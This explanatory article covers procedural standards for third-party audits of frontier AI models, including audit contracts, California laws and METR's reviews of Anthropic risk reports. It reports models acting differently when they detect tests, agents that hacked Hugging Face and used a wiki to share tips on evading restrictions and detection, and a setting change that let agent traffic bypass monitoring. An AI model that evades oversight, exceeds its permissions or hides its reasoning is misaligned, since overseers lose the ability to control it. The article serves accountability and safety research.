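# Procedural Standards for Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Models

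## What is a third-party audit of a frontier AI model?

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI model, an outside organisation examines a highly capable general-purpose AI model or the company that trained it. It tests the model or the company's practices and checks the company's safety claims, using information that the public does not have. The nearest familiar parallel is financial auditing, in which auditors read a firm's confidential books and publish an opinion that investors can rely on. Audits of AI companies are much newer and have far fewer rules. At the end of 2025, most outsiders who tested the leading models still had only an ordinary user's access. By November 2026, outside researchers had office space at Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, and its rival OpenAI had signed agreements to let others in.

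### Definitions

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest set of definitions. Some of its nearly fifty contributors work for organisations that test AI models, so some of the people these definitions describe helped write them. The paper counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available on a broad set of capability benchmarks. A model can therefore lose frontier status without changing, as better models appear. The definition uses capability rather than computing power or research spending because capability bears more directly on the harm a system could do.

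A developer is a company that trains a frontier AI model from scratch or substantially extends an existing one, for instance by training it further. A firm that only builds a product on someone else's model is not a developer in this sense. The evaluator is the outside organisation or person that carries out the audit.

Testing a model, verifying a claim and auditing an organisation are different tasks. Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help anyone plan a cyberattack. An evaluator can test the model by sending it several hundred hacking requests and counting how many it answers. If the developer also says that a filter stopped 99 per cent of such requests in its own trials, the evaluator can verify that claim by rerunning the trials or reading the logs. An audit of the organisation includes both testing and verification, and also examines whether the filter runs on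 every version of the model (including versions that only employees use), who can switch it off, and what the company did the last time it failed.

Brundage and colleagues argue for the organisational view because an accurate assessment of one component can give a misleading picture of the whole, a mistake they call an abstraction error. A model can cause harm without being released to the public if employees use it internally or someone steals it. They therefore define an audit as verifying the developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, which requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". They write that frontier AI auditing, under this definition, did not yet exist in December 2025. Common usage is looser and covers any outside examination that tests a model or a developer's practices and checks the developer's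 safety claims using non-public information.

Developers already test their own models, with far better access than any outsider has, but they have a conflict of interest because the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also competing on capability, speed and market position. Publishing everything would not solve this, since some details would help attackers and many others need an expert to interpret them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, gives a milder rationale for using outsiders, saying that they can confirm a developer's claims, bring independent methods and supplement its expertise. The Forum recommends such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves developers considerable discretion, and participation has been voluntary.

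Even a thorough audit does not guarantee safety. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is "very difficult" to learn much from test results about untested settings. Financial auditors call a version of this problem the expectations gap. The public believes that an audit rules out fraud, but auditors see their job as more limited.

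### The evaluators

The field is small, a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate that NPR quotes. These names recur most often:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' own assessments of risk.
- Apollo Research tests whether models behave deceptively or covertly work against their developers' intentions.
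- Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco that builds public tools for understanding AI systems.
- Redwood Research concentrates on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release, as does its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Two other bodies work on standards for third-party audits and evaluations. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which has its own director of standards. The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of evaluation organisations, chaired by Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance. Transluce promised "a new standard for independent evaluations" in its invitation to the Forum's public launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*. Several organisations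 have since adopted the Forum's AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum operating conditions for an evaluation.

### From the interface to the office

In the first outside tests, developers gave a few organisations early access to a nearly finished model through its interface. The testers sent it queries, studied the answers and reported back before release. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access, because the tester sees nothing of the model's inner workings. The British and American government institutes found safety problems in this period that developers fixed before release, though the institutes sometimes had more than black-box access.

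The limits of the method were clear by September 2025, when AISI and Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, they found the model better than its predecessors at recognising tests and apparently inclined to behave well when it did. About 13 per cent of the time, it called out the tester or refused to answer. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the internal patterns associated with that recognition, which they could not have done with access only to the interface. The model remarked on tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

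Transluce reported a related effect in August 2026. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Transluce's researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the model tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so a tester is less likely to notice that recognition.

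By then, a few evaluators had obtained more than access to a model through an interface. METR, for example, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, and they count METR's review among the first audits to reach the lowest level. That review was an exception. In their survey of practice at the end of 2025, most assessments were one-off and covered models but seldom the organisations behind them. The contracts were confidential and written case by case.

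Incidents in summer 2026 drew attention to the organisations that build the models. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had hacked Hugging Face, an open-source repository, on their own initiative. It later emerged that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to share tips on evading restrictions and detection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Anthropic also had safety incidents. Querying a finished model would probably have uncovered neither OpenAI episode, because the problems were in how the company ran its agents and, in the wiki case, what it chose to disclose.

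On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, or "pace the frontier". He proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted the first measure immediately and on its own. The evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control, though Anthropic kept a right to redact certain sensitive material. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices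 it claims to follow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea good and said his company would do the same.

In this arrangement, called embedded assessment, evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually work on its premises. Pledges to allow such assessments came before the rules for them. Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said that the details were "still being worked out", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent" of the companies they examine.

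Amodei (2026) wrote in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House accord, a voluntary pledge by six technology companies, called for similar steps. OpenAI announced its own pilot the same month. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the pilot falls far short of what the company promised. The disagreement is partly about what "employee-level access" originally meant.

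### Substantive and procedural standards

A substantive standard is a rule about what counts as safe enough. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to add further safeguards once a model reaches specified thresholds of capability and risk. A procedural standard is a rule about how to run the audit, such as AEF-1's advice that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

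In a disclosure that NPR describes, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, compared the 20-day figure with its own experience. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, so SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work, but it received only four. Even if a developer has an excellent rule about dangerous biological capability, an evaluator with four days may not be able to find out whether the model has crossed the threshold it sets. Good procedure is also of little use when the standard being checked is weak. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer whose only claim is that it "thought about safety before deploying this system". An evaluator could verify that claim with great care and people would still learn little from the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure developers against laws and industry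 best practice as well as the developers' own promises.

Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports must include. AEF-1 is a start, but it is voluntary, and the SecureBio case suggests that it does little to constrain a developer in a hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, thinks the problem is that the companies hold nearly all the bargaining power.

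### The procedural questions

The matters that need rules are fairly easy to name, and the parties to the newest audits have begun to name them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings for scoping, the on-site environment, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes, deals with several of the same points. Every audit has to answer these questions, whether in a contract, under a published rule or by default:

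1. Who appoints the evaluator, and who pays? Anthropic chose Accenture and funds its work directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, whereas METR was to use its own money.
2. What is in scope? SecureBio's current task at Anthropic is to review one chapter of a risk report. METR's work at OpenAI centres on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.
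3. What access does the evaluator get? METR's staff at Anthropic have company hardware and can use internal systems, but customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture are off limits. Documents may matter less than people: Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none.
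4. How long does the audit last? Outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Amodei's proposal has no end date.
5. How does the evaluator record evidence? Brundage and colleagues list sources that range from system logs and signed management statements to casual conversations with employees. Someone else can check a log a year later, but a remark over lunch is lost unless the evaluator wrote it down.
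6. When may the developer reply? They would give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without undue influence on the conclusions. That is harder to arrange if the developer sees the conclusions in draft.
7. Who may redact the report, and on what grounds? Anthropic may remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".
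8. What does the evaluator publish, and does it need permission? Some evaluators put full reports on their own websites. Other findings reach the public only as a few lines in a system card, the report that a developer issues with a new model. At Anthropic, evaluators in the lowest of three tiers of access need the company's approval to publish.
9. Where do serious concerns go? An evaluator who discovers a danger halfway through an audit might tell the safety team, the board, a regulator or the public, and the choice may matter more than anything in the final report.
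10. How do the parties settle disputes? METR can publicly question a redaction at Anthropic as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. That gives it a right to protest, which is a weaker remedy than a ruling from someone neutral.

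## What do contracts and laws settle, and what do they leave open?

The rules of an audit come from the contract between the developer and the evaluator, and from any applicable law. As of November 2026, most of them come from the contract. Existing laws mainly cover whether an audit must take place and who may carry it out, with little on how evaluators should conduct it. But no contract can cover everything an audit might turn up. When an issue isn't covered, the developer usually decides what happens, because it controls the building, the computers and its employees' time.

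### What engagement agreements cover

Most engagement agreements, the contracts that set the terms of audits, are private. Outsiders know some of the terms because an evaluator described them in a report or a company announced them. These known terms may be more generous than is typical, since a company has more reason to announce generous terms than restrictive ones.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes what an agreement for an embedded assessment should contain. Five of its eight authors are at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The proposal draws on the terms that METR obtained at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is not a survey of signed contracts. It also borrows from cybersecurity, where a company and the testers it hires to attack its network agree on written rules of engagement beforehand.

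Confidentiality and security clauses protect the developer. They may require evaluators to sign a non-disclosure agreement, pass background checks, work on company laptops and accept an escort. The developer may log what evaluators open and limit them to the systems the task requires. Other clauses cover whether evaluators may take notes and copies off the premises, how long they may keep them, and who holds sensitive material afterwards. Charnock and colleagues see good reasons for these controls but warn that a developer with too much power over an evaluator's notes can damage the audit's independence.

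An access clause lists the systems, documents and employees that the evaluators may examine, ideally with a procedure for requesting more. Little is public about how evaluators are paid, beyond Anthropic's contrasting arrangements with Accenture and METR. Charnock and colleagues, following the AI Evaluator Forum, would rule out any payment that depends on the result.

Publication terms have differed widely, even for the same evaluator. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could publish without their approval. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, their terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block all the findings, as long as the public learned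 that the audit took place, when, and why. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to allow an audit, but the company would be most likely to block the findings that readers most needed to see.

Liability clauses matter because a security test can look like an attack. An evaluator has permission to try to get past a company's internal controls, but only within limits. Charnock and colleagues propose a safe harbour, the developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Cases at the edge of that scope are difficult, such as when a test of one system leads into another.

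The agreement may also need a plan for court orders. Once a developer has shared board minutes or incident reports with outsiders, a court may be able to compel their disclosure. The parties can agree that the evaluator will warn the developer, where the law allows, and ask for confidential treatment.

### Why an audit contract is incomplete

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete to some degree, either because the parties cannot foresee what will matter or because agreeing on a rule would take more effort than the rule seems worth. A contract to paint a kitchen can be nearly complete, but a contract to renovate a two-hundred-year-old house cannot, because the price and timetable depend on what is under the floor, which nobody knows.

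One reason to have an audit is to find problems that nobody has thought to list. METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 is an example. Anthropic had a system for monitoring the AI agents that worked inside the company, but it covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing one setting changed the label and let the traffic bypass the monitoring entirely. Charnock and colleagues report that METR thought some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A lawyer drafting the access clause beforehand could hardly have listed the files needed to find them.

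The length of an audit is hard to fix in advance for the same reason. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but spent six, because early versions of their report had limitations they could address only by going back. OpenAI had to agree to the extra visits.

Cost explains other gaps. Charnock and colleagues expect clauses on safe harbour and disclosure to make agreements more complex and expensive to negotiate, and they suggest templates as a starting point. Time may be scarcer than money, since an outside tester with ten days' notice of a release could spend all ten negotiating how to settle disputes that may never arise.

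A gap can also suit one side, and the other side may be reluctant to mention it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She was worried about what evaluators leave out of their findings. The same fear of losing access would discourage an evaluator from negotiating over a dispute clause, because doing so suggests to a prospective host that the evaluator expects a dispute.

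### Who fills the gaps

When a contract does not cover a situation, the power to decide what happens normally belongs to whoever owns the asset involved. Economists call this power the residual right of control. In an audit, the owner is nearly always the developer. If the agreement does not mention a set of logs, the evaluators cannot read them unless the developer grants access. If it has no provision for an extension, the audit ends on the planned date, even if the evaluators have not finished investigating.

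Evaluators write the report and hold the draft, but if they have promised to keep all non-public information secret, they need the developer's consent to publish any of it that the publication clause does not expressly release. The terms of the OpenAI investigation came close to this arrangement.

The agreement may also not specify what happens if the developer ignores a serious finding. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's public report on the Anthropic pilot describes no formal procedure for that case. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings, so the gap did no harm in those cases, but it is unclear what METR could have done if the company had refused to act.

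Evaluators have some leverage. They can decline the next engagement or tell readers what they were unable to examine. METR and Redwood did the latter at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved in the attack or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and their report describes these limits and the significance of the redactions. Disclosure helps readers discount the findings accordingly, but it does not give evaluators access to the missing data.

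Careful drafting can shift some power from the developer to evaluators without anyone having to predict what access they will need. Charnock and colleagues would have the agreement guarantee evaluators the same access as the developer's own risk-assessment staff, as Anthropic promised in September. If the company then installed a new logging system and its internal risk team could read the logs, evaluators could read them too. If evaluators requested anything further, the developer would have to agree or give them a specific reason for refusing.

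The parties could still disagree about whether the reason was good enough. Unless their agreement names someone to settle the dispute, their only recourse is a court, which would probably take longer than the audit.

### Laws and pledges that call for an audit

A legislature could remove some of these decisions from the developer's control. So far, legislation has mainly created demand for audits.

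Charnock and colleagues quote two texts that require outside evaluations or audits. Appendix 3.5 in the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign the code to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It also requires them to retain a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section".

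Under the European code, outsiders test models, while under the Illinois act they check whether a company has met its statutory duties, which is closer to an audit of the organisation. The Illinois act also specifies that the audit is annual and that the developer hires the evaluator.

Several American proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to audit AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes and criticises the leading version, in which the state sets safety outcomes and licensed IVOs compete to certify that developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and a nonprofit called Fathom turned a related proposal into model legislation. Supporters argue that private verifiers work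 more closely with the technology than any government agency does and can keep technical standards current. Critics object that developers would choose and pay the bodies that certify them.

The IVO model leaves much of the audit procedure to the IVOs. Unless the licence sets common rules, two IVOs could audit similar companies in quite different ways.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would apply the model nationally. According to AI Frontiers, the largest developers would have to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Contracts now leave the parties to decide whether an evaluator can report to a government body, but under the bill it could do so even if the developer objected. The bill has moved slowly. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that Ted Lieu, a co-chair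 of the House AI caucus, had called for a committee vote in September.

Some states have gone ahead on a smaller scale. In the spring, Connecticut enacted a pilot programme that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not shield it completely. Virginia has told a state commission to study the approach.

According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, developers should monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Internal teams should deal with the risks identified, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the findings and the company's response. The accord therefore provides a route for serious findings within the company, but it does not define who qualifies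 as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep to the accord with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from formal qualifications for assessors.

### California's two statutes

California regulates the evaluators more than the audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls it the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. The rules are in two statutes that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary official status for expert evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register.

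The legislative record shows that SB 813 became law, although AI Frontiers reports that it failed. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 37 votes to none on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the text and the recent votes. The act became Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026 on the day Newsom signed it.

Lawmakers did abandon the version that AI Frontiers describes, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In an early draft, the state attorney general would have designated private certifying bodies, and courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. A later draft created a state commission on AI standards. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version in which the commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard"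 and an "advanced safety standard" for assessments. Lawmakers removed the presumption, the commission and both standards before the final vote.

In the enacted text, an IVO is an evaluator that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency has to write the criteria and must consider an applicant's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest and its independence from the companies it assesses. It also has to develop procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over misstatements in audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards.

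No developer has to hire an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary and effective 1 January. An audit may still help a developer in court. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. How the audit was conducted could therefore matter, because the claimant's lawyers would have good reason to ask what the evaluators saw and who edited the report.

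*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) applies to audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so AB 1405 probably covers an audit of whether a developer follows its framework. It may not cover an exploratory test of a model. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before they sell or conduct a covered audit.

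A registered evaluator must give the developer a written report that states the scope, the results and the evidence for them, suggests remedies where appropriate, and lists any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". That last requirement would have covered the limits that METR and Redwood described at OpenAI. But the act does not require the report to be published, so a developer that refused access may be the only reader of the evaluator's complaint about it.

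Another provision requires registered evaluators to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. This could conflict with existing contracts, because developers may want agreements that forbid off-site copies or require evaluators to delete their notes. An evaluator could hardly comply with both unless a third party held the material, an option that Charnock and colleagues mention for sensitive notes.

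AB 1405 requires evaluators to follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If evaluators adopted a shared rule on, for example, how long a developer may spend reviewing a draft, a regulator might come to treat it as binding under this clause. Without such shared rules, the clause requires very little. Licensed accountants can satisfy the act's requirements on reports and independence by following their profession's existing standards. Specialist evaluators such as METR have far less to draw on, mainly recent, voluntary documents such as AEF-1.

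The act may also make procedures easier to compare. Each registered evaluator must file a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies, and the agency will publish it, except for trade secrets. IVOs must send the agency and the Legislature yearly summaries of their standards and methods. Currently, an evaluator that wants to copy a rival's procedures has to piece them together from reports and announcements.

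The table shows how the two statutes handle the ten procedural questions from the previous section. "Settled" means the text contains a rule the parties could apply, "named but undefined" means it mentions the point without a usable rule, and "silent" means it has no rule. The last column gives examples from the other texts.

| Question | SB 813 | AB 1405 | Example from another text |
|---|---|---|---|
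| Who appoints and pays? | Payment settled: market rates, never tied to the result. Appointment: silent | Payment settled: reasonable compensation is acceptable. Appointment: silent | Illinois SB 315: the developer retains the evaluator |
| What is in scope? | Named but undefined: controls necessary to comply with state law | Named but undefined: same definition, and the report must state the scope | EU code: evaluations of models |
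| What access? | Silent | Named but undefined: the report must disclose material gaps | |
| How long does it last? | Silent | Silent | Illinois SB 315: one audit a year, which fixes the frequency only |
| How to record evidence? | Named but undefined: an IVO needs "adequate documentation" | Settled: keep supporting documents for at least ten years | |
| When may the developer reply? | Silent | Silent | |
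| Who may redact? | Silent on audit reports. Settled for the IVO's filings with the state | Silent on audit reports. Settled for the evaluator's operating procedure | |
| What does the evaluator publish? | Silent on audit reports | Silent: the report goes to the developer | |
| Where do serious concerns go? | Silent | Silent | FRONTIER Act bill: IVOs would report to federal overseers |
| How to settle disputes? | Silent | Silent | |

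Some of these answers are narrower than they look. SB 813 has a sensible redaction rule, but it covers only the paperwork that an IVO files about itself, not what a developer may cut from an audit report. The rule requires whoever removes something to describe what it was and why, as far as secrecy permits, and to keep the original for five years. AB 1405 protects only whistleblowers who work for the evaluator and report that it has broken the act. The act also guarantees a right to reply to evaluators that face removal from the register, but neither statute gives that right to a developer that faces a damaging report.

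The Government Operations Agency can fill some of the gaps because AB 1405 lets it adopt regulations and additional professional standards. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, an executive order Newsom issued on 18 September requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to finish key work on the register by 1 December 2027.

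The same order asked a group of experts, including Hadfield, whether California should go further, for instance by requiring frontier developers to host IVOs on site. Newsom released their recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning evaluators to developers instead of letting developers hire them.

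If California adopted these ideas, developers would have to accept audits that are now optional, and the answers in the table's first row would change. The group also wants state officials to have the power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model, which could give evaluators somewhere to take an urgent warning. These are only recommendations for now, but legislators can introduce bills based on them when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

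## How have evaluators run the audits done so far?

METR has published the fullest accounts of how audits ran. Between October 2025 and May 2026 it published three reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR researchers have also worked inside Anthropic and, with Redwood Research, inside OpenAI. All of these audits were voluntary, and METR called several pilots.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

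In a review, METR mainly checks an argument. Anthropic writes a report explaining why it thinks the risk from a model is low, and METR reads the confidential version, asks for more evidence and judges whether the explanation is sound. METR rates the main claims on whether they have enough information behind them and how rigorous the reasoning is, and states whether it agrees. It also classifies the problems it finds as minor, significant or critical. A critical problem is serious enough to make METR disagree with the report's key conclusion, and none of the three reviews contains one.

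The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). "Sabotage risk" means the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and asked METR to comment publicly on both the argument and the planned redactions. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a draft to a small team at METR. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel but at first could not discuss the material with the rest of METR.

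METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions its assessment depended on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce certain dangerous capabilities. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, and asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, whom METR could contact privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is weak support for a long list of answers.

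Anthropic first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to hide incriminating reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had to take other answers on trust. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into the newer models.

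The review took ten weeks, and both documents changed several times. An earlier version of METR's text listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explains that Anthropic had dealt with many of its points, and that some of the remaining issues were new. But METR published only the final text, so readers cannot see most of what it removed.

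METR judged Anthropic's redactions by their scope, their stated reasons, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and their bearing on its own disagreements. It found them justified, but asked Anthropic to summarise one set of withheld facts, which Anthropic did. Under their non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic also had to approve METR's own text, and it made no changes. The two sides had only an informal understanding that this check was meant to prevent leaks and gave Anthropic no say over METR's conclusions.

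The second review was much quicker, taking 29 days. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared its draft report on 11 February, METR asked about more than two dozen points, and Anthropic had a draft review by 25 February. Anthropic revised its report in response and sent METR the new version on 3 March. METR wrote a separate review of each version, which it had not done in October, and published both on 12 March.

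The second version is mostly shorter. METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already resolved, and it reproduces all nine in an appendix. In one of the significant issues, METR objected that Anthropic had traced dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning, when other stages of training could plausibly produce them too. METR (2026) recommends the review of the February version because that is the version METR originally received.

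METR also marked points it had dropped or downgraded because of information Anthropic shared privately. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and METR at first had a significant issue with the information about the results. METR downgraded the issue to minor after Anthropic shared more, including that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks. Readers can therefore tell that private evidence changed METR's assessment, and roughly what that evidence was, without seeing it themselves.

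Anthropic withheld five passages from the public report. METR accepted all five redactions, but for one it would have added "operational security" to Anthropic's stated reason of public safety. METR also reworded one minor issue in its own review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. It disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, attributed this to the pilot stage of the process, and said it wanted future checks to cover redactions only. METR was free throughout to say that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have been noticeable.

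METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. An evaluator that has to report before release doesn't have that evidence, so METR's agreement is a poor guide to what it would have concluded at that stage.

The third review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), had a narrower scope. It covers only the section in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Its official review began on 6 March, when Anthropic shared a confidential supplement, and METR also used non-public evidence from the previous review. It sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25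 March and a full draft on 14 April. Two finished versions followed on 27 April, and the *Updates* page on METR's website gives 8 May as the publication date.

Anthropic again held a veto but made no redactions to this review. METR agreed with the company's conclusion but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. METR based its agreement substantially on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

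None of the three reviews mentions payment. METR explained in a later report that its standard policy is to take no money from the developer for an assessment but to accept free use of the developer's models. Two more reviews followed in October and November 2026, each on one section of Anthropic's August risk report.

### What the May versions record

The two versions of the May review show how a finding can be removed from a report. Anthropic had based its case mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

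Five of the 16 had originally given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and explained that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its March review, METR accepted that all five had changed their answers, although it worried that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. During the May review, Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing. METR had repeated the error in March and could correct it only because it was able to ask again during a second review.

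In the original May version, METR listed the miscount as a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In the updated version, METR lists no issues under that heading and explains in a footnote that it assumes Anthropic will correct the report. METR also removed a minor issue, which was that Anthropic had slightly overstated the result by leaving out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements.

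In March METR updated its review after receiving a revised report, but in May it updated the review because it expected a revised report. It promised a further update if Anthropic's actual changes materially affected its opinions. METR's advice to read the original is sound, because someone who read only the updated summary would learn from the footnote that one answer was missing, but not that METR had treated the miscount as a significant issue.

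The appendix compares only the two versions of 27 April. By then Anthropic had already seen the list of disagreements and the draft, and METR does not list what it changed between those stages. The appendix therefore covers only the last step of the exchange, in which METR dropped two issues and kept its overall conclusion. Readers cannot tell from it whether the earlier changes were as small.

### Audits on the developer's premises

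METR's March review recommended that Anthropic test its own safeguards by attacking them, including the system that monitors its AI agents. METR soon reported on such a test, in which one of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking some of the monitoring and security systems that Anthropic describes in its report on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) writes that Anthropic gave him substantial access to relevant systems and information, and that Anthropic's staff answered questions and gave feedback throughout.

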